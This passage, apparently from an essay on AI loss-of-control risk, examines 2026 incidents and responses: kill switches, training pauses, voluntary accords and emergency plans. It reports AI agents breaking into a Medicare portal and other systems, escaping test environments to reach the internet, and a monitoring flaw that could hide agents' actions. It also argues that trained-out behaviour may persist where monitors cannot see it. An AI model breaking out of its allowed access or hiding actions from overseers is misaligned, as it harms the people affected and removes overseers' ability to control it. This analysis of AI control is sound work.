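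The Medicare case took longer to come out. The agent broke into the portal in June, and the public learned of it in September. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack. If that review uncovered the Medicare break-in, the company was unaware of it for almost three weeks at least. Anthropic found its April breach only when it went back through old test runs.

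Outsiders have also noticed incidents before the developer did. Irregular, which runs security tests for OpenAI, told the company on 29 July that its models had broken into a real website during an exercise because somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

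Sceptics can fairly reply that OpenAI was not using its best monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the delay came from a decision about where to use monitoring, which developers can change, and OpenAI seems to have done so. When the model contacted the chatbot on 20 September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), and the company told the public five days later. The time to notice fell from a week to 15 minutes in about two months, which is a large improvement.

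But these times cover only the incidents that somebody noticed, which is another selection effect. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes. If an agent used such a flaw successfully, the incident would not appear in the detection statistics.

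### Stopping a model

On 20 September people noticed the problem quickly but struggled to stop the run. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, which caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Barrett and colleagues recommend a safety engineering method that treats any such arrangement as a loop of sensors, controllers and actuators, which are the parts that carry out a decision. Here the sensor worked, the human controller hesitated and the actuator failed. Schmidt's remark covers the sensor and presupposes a working controller and actuator.

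OpenAI has since built a better actuator, called Control Room. Every research job gets an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If somebody withdraws permission, output stops within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if Control Room goes down. This deals with part of Russell's worry about machines that resist being switched off, because the job doesn't have to obey a shutdown command. The job may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

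CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. Indecision caused part of the delay in September, and a faster switch doesn't prevent that. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own research computers. A copy of a model running elsewhere would not need its permission to run, so the switch has to work before a model escapes.

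Yudkowsky thinks any human response might be too slow. In a 2008 paper that Shermer quotes, he imagined a mind a million times as fast as a human brain, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Such a mind would have more than a year to think before Control Room took effect, and the delay in September would have given it about 290 years. This is an extreme case, and thinking time is not the only limit on an agent. The September model had to wait for an outside chatbot, and got an answer only after raising its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds.

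### Stopping a programme

Developers can also stop whole programmes of work, which is harder because it costs them money and sets them back against competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, from late July |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
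| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | A newer version came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Some tests that gave models internet access | Temporarily |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI said it used the first pause to strengthen and test its research environments, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. They did not stop the September model from getting out a month after OpenAI announced them.

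OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is the kind of refinement LeCun and Agar hope for. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* (2026).

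Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, according to the article, which also relays accounts from employees of both companies that some unreleased models are harder to control than earlier ones. The companies have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratory or ending the training of more advanced ones, but neither has announced a general halt. Keeping a model inside would be only a partial remedy, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never left OpenAI.

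Some AI companies have stopped for safety's sake, but the stops were short, each company decided for itself when to end them, and some work continued throughout. They are also weak evidence about whether a company would stop for two years if the repairs took that long.

### Whether companies will choose to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reason is that a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful. This argument is sensible for any one company, but if every company accepts it, none will stop in a close race, when mistakes are most likely.

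Control over AI as a whole also depends on the least careful developer. Suppose that six companies are each able to build a dangerous system, and that each has a 95% chance of holding back until the system is safe. The chance that all six hold back is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%,

so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one goes ahead. The calculation assumes that they decide independently. A shared rule could make them all hold back together, while a race could make them all go ahead.

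On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the accord commits companies to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he suggested a way to begin. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on a limit to their models' capability and stay below it until they can monitor the models better. He would compare models by how well they predict the next fragment of text.

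The measure has weaknesses. Each company tests on different data, and training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine it with other measures. It is still a proposal, and no company has to follow it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in pretraining and called for a federal law, arguing that only a law can ensure wide compliance. His proposals include risk assessments before each new round of training and a regulator with the power to ban a release (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). He stressed that no incident had caused the delay, and admitted that smaller-scale research was continuing. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it was willing to disappoint new investors to some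 extent. But in February it had decided that it could not promise to pause.

### When refinement works

Refinement made jet engines safe because the industry survived most engine failures and could observe them. An engine that breaks up on a test stand leaves a broken part to examine. Barrett and colleagues write that traditional hazard analysis works best when engineers can trace a failure to a faulty component, in a system that behaves predictably and does not learn. AI meets these conditions poorly. An AI system may do exactly what its training taught it and still be dangerous, in which case there is no faulty component to find.

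The incidents of 2026 were survivable and eventually visible. Developers responded by repairing networks, adding monitors and building Control Room. Those who think runaway AI is likely don't dispute this, but they deny that the decisive failure will be survivable or visible.

Refinement could go well for years and still leave such a failure in place. Suppose a series of models has 100 dangerous tendencies, of which 95 cause visible failures and five do not. Each year developers remove half of the visible ones. After five years about three visible tendencies are left, and the number of incidents has fallen by 97%. After ten years there will probably be none, and the record will look almost perfect even though all five hidden tendencies remain.

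The example assumes that the two groups are unrelated, which may be wrong. If a hidden tendency has the same cause as a visible one, removing the visible one could remove both. But training a model to stop doing something that monitors can see might teach it to do the same thing where they can't. Agar could reply that early, clumsy systems would be bad at hiding a tendency, but this helps only if those systems have the tendency. OpenAI describes a recent model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its test environment, where previous models had stopped and gone back to the user. Nobody could have trained this habit out of the earlier models, because they didn't have it. The company did notice the habit in internal use, however, as Agar would predict.

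The disagreement is therefore about how often dangerous tendencies first appear in a system that can already hide them. Refinement probably removes a large part of the risk, but it can't justify a probability of one in a million without evidence that these tendencies almost never first appear that late.

### Plans for regaining control

In their playbook for loss of control, Stix and colleagues argue that society is likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They consider it highly likely that society would then face such a threat eventually, but they give no probability. Since they don't expect anyone to rule out every malfunction, they want institutions to hold off a loss of control indefinitely. Developers and their customers would give each system only the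 access its task requires, and governments would prepare emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

These institutions would have to keep working indefinitely. Even to keep the risk at one in a million over a century, their probability of failure could average no more than one in 100 million per year. Few human institutions have lasted a century, let alone worked that reliably.

Gruetzemacher starts later, when systems are already operating outside anyone's control. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and only earlier precautions could have. If it is merely very costly, the right plan depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. (He calls the cases without such an adversary "accidental", which is narrower than "intended by no human".)

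When there is no adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices collapse. They range from a kill switch at one company to an emergency shutdown across several countries. Control Room belongs at the bottom of this range. He thinks authorities could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. An adversary would adapt to fixed rules, so in that case he recommends increasingly severe steps that national security officials would have to authorise. The most drastic is to shut down power and other critical infrastructure.

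Even after people contained a hostile AI, dormant copies of it might remain on scattered devices. If people restored the networks before removing those copies, the AI could spread again. Gruetzemacher therefore wants authorities to eliminate the threat before they relax any restrictions.

He puts much of his hope in preparation that doesn't depend on outwitting a superintelligence. People could keep a way to shut down power stations physically, which no software could override. They could also stockpile food and medicines and build spare power capacity. These reserves would save lives in a shutdown, and officials who knew the country could cope would be more willing to order one. Schmidt's remark assumes that people will be willing to turn the computers off, and these preparations make that more likely.

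These are proposals, and nobody has tried the larger ones in a real emergency. Gruetzemacher leaves out how authorities would detect a loss of control and confirm it, and he accepts that some cases might unfold faster than people can make decisions. The 2026 incidents suggest that detection and response time are both weak points, since OpenAI took at least a week to discover one attack and hours to end a run its monitors had already flagged.

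### Which policy a forecast assumes

The probability of runaway AI depends partly on what companies and governments decide to do, so forecasters should state which decisions they assume. In the simplest case, where the only possible policies are restraint and an unrestrained race, the overall risk is the average of the risks under each, weighted by how likely each policy is.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 0.1% if developers show restraint and 5% if they race. If one forecaster assumes restraint and the other assumes a race, their published estimates will differ by a factor of fifty, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is. A third forecaster who considers restraint and a race equally likely will estimate about 2.6%.

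The same weighting limits how far confidence in human control can lower an estimate. Someone who gives a race a 1% chance of ending in irreversible loss of control can call that outcome astronomically unlikely only if they also put the chance of such a race below one in 10,000. That would be a bold forecast after a year in which a leading company withdrew its promise to pause and six companies signed an unenforceable accord.
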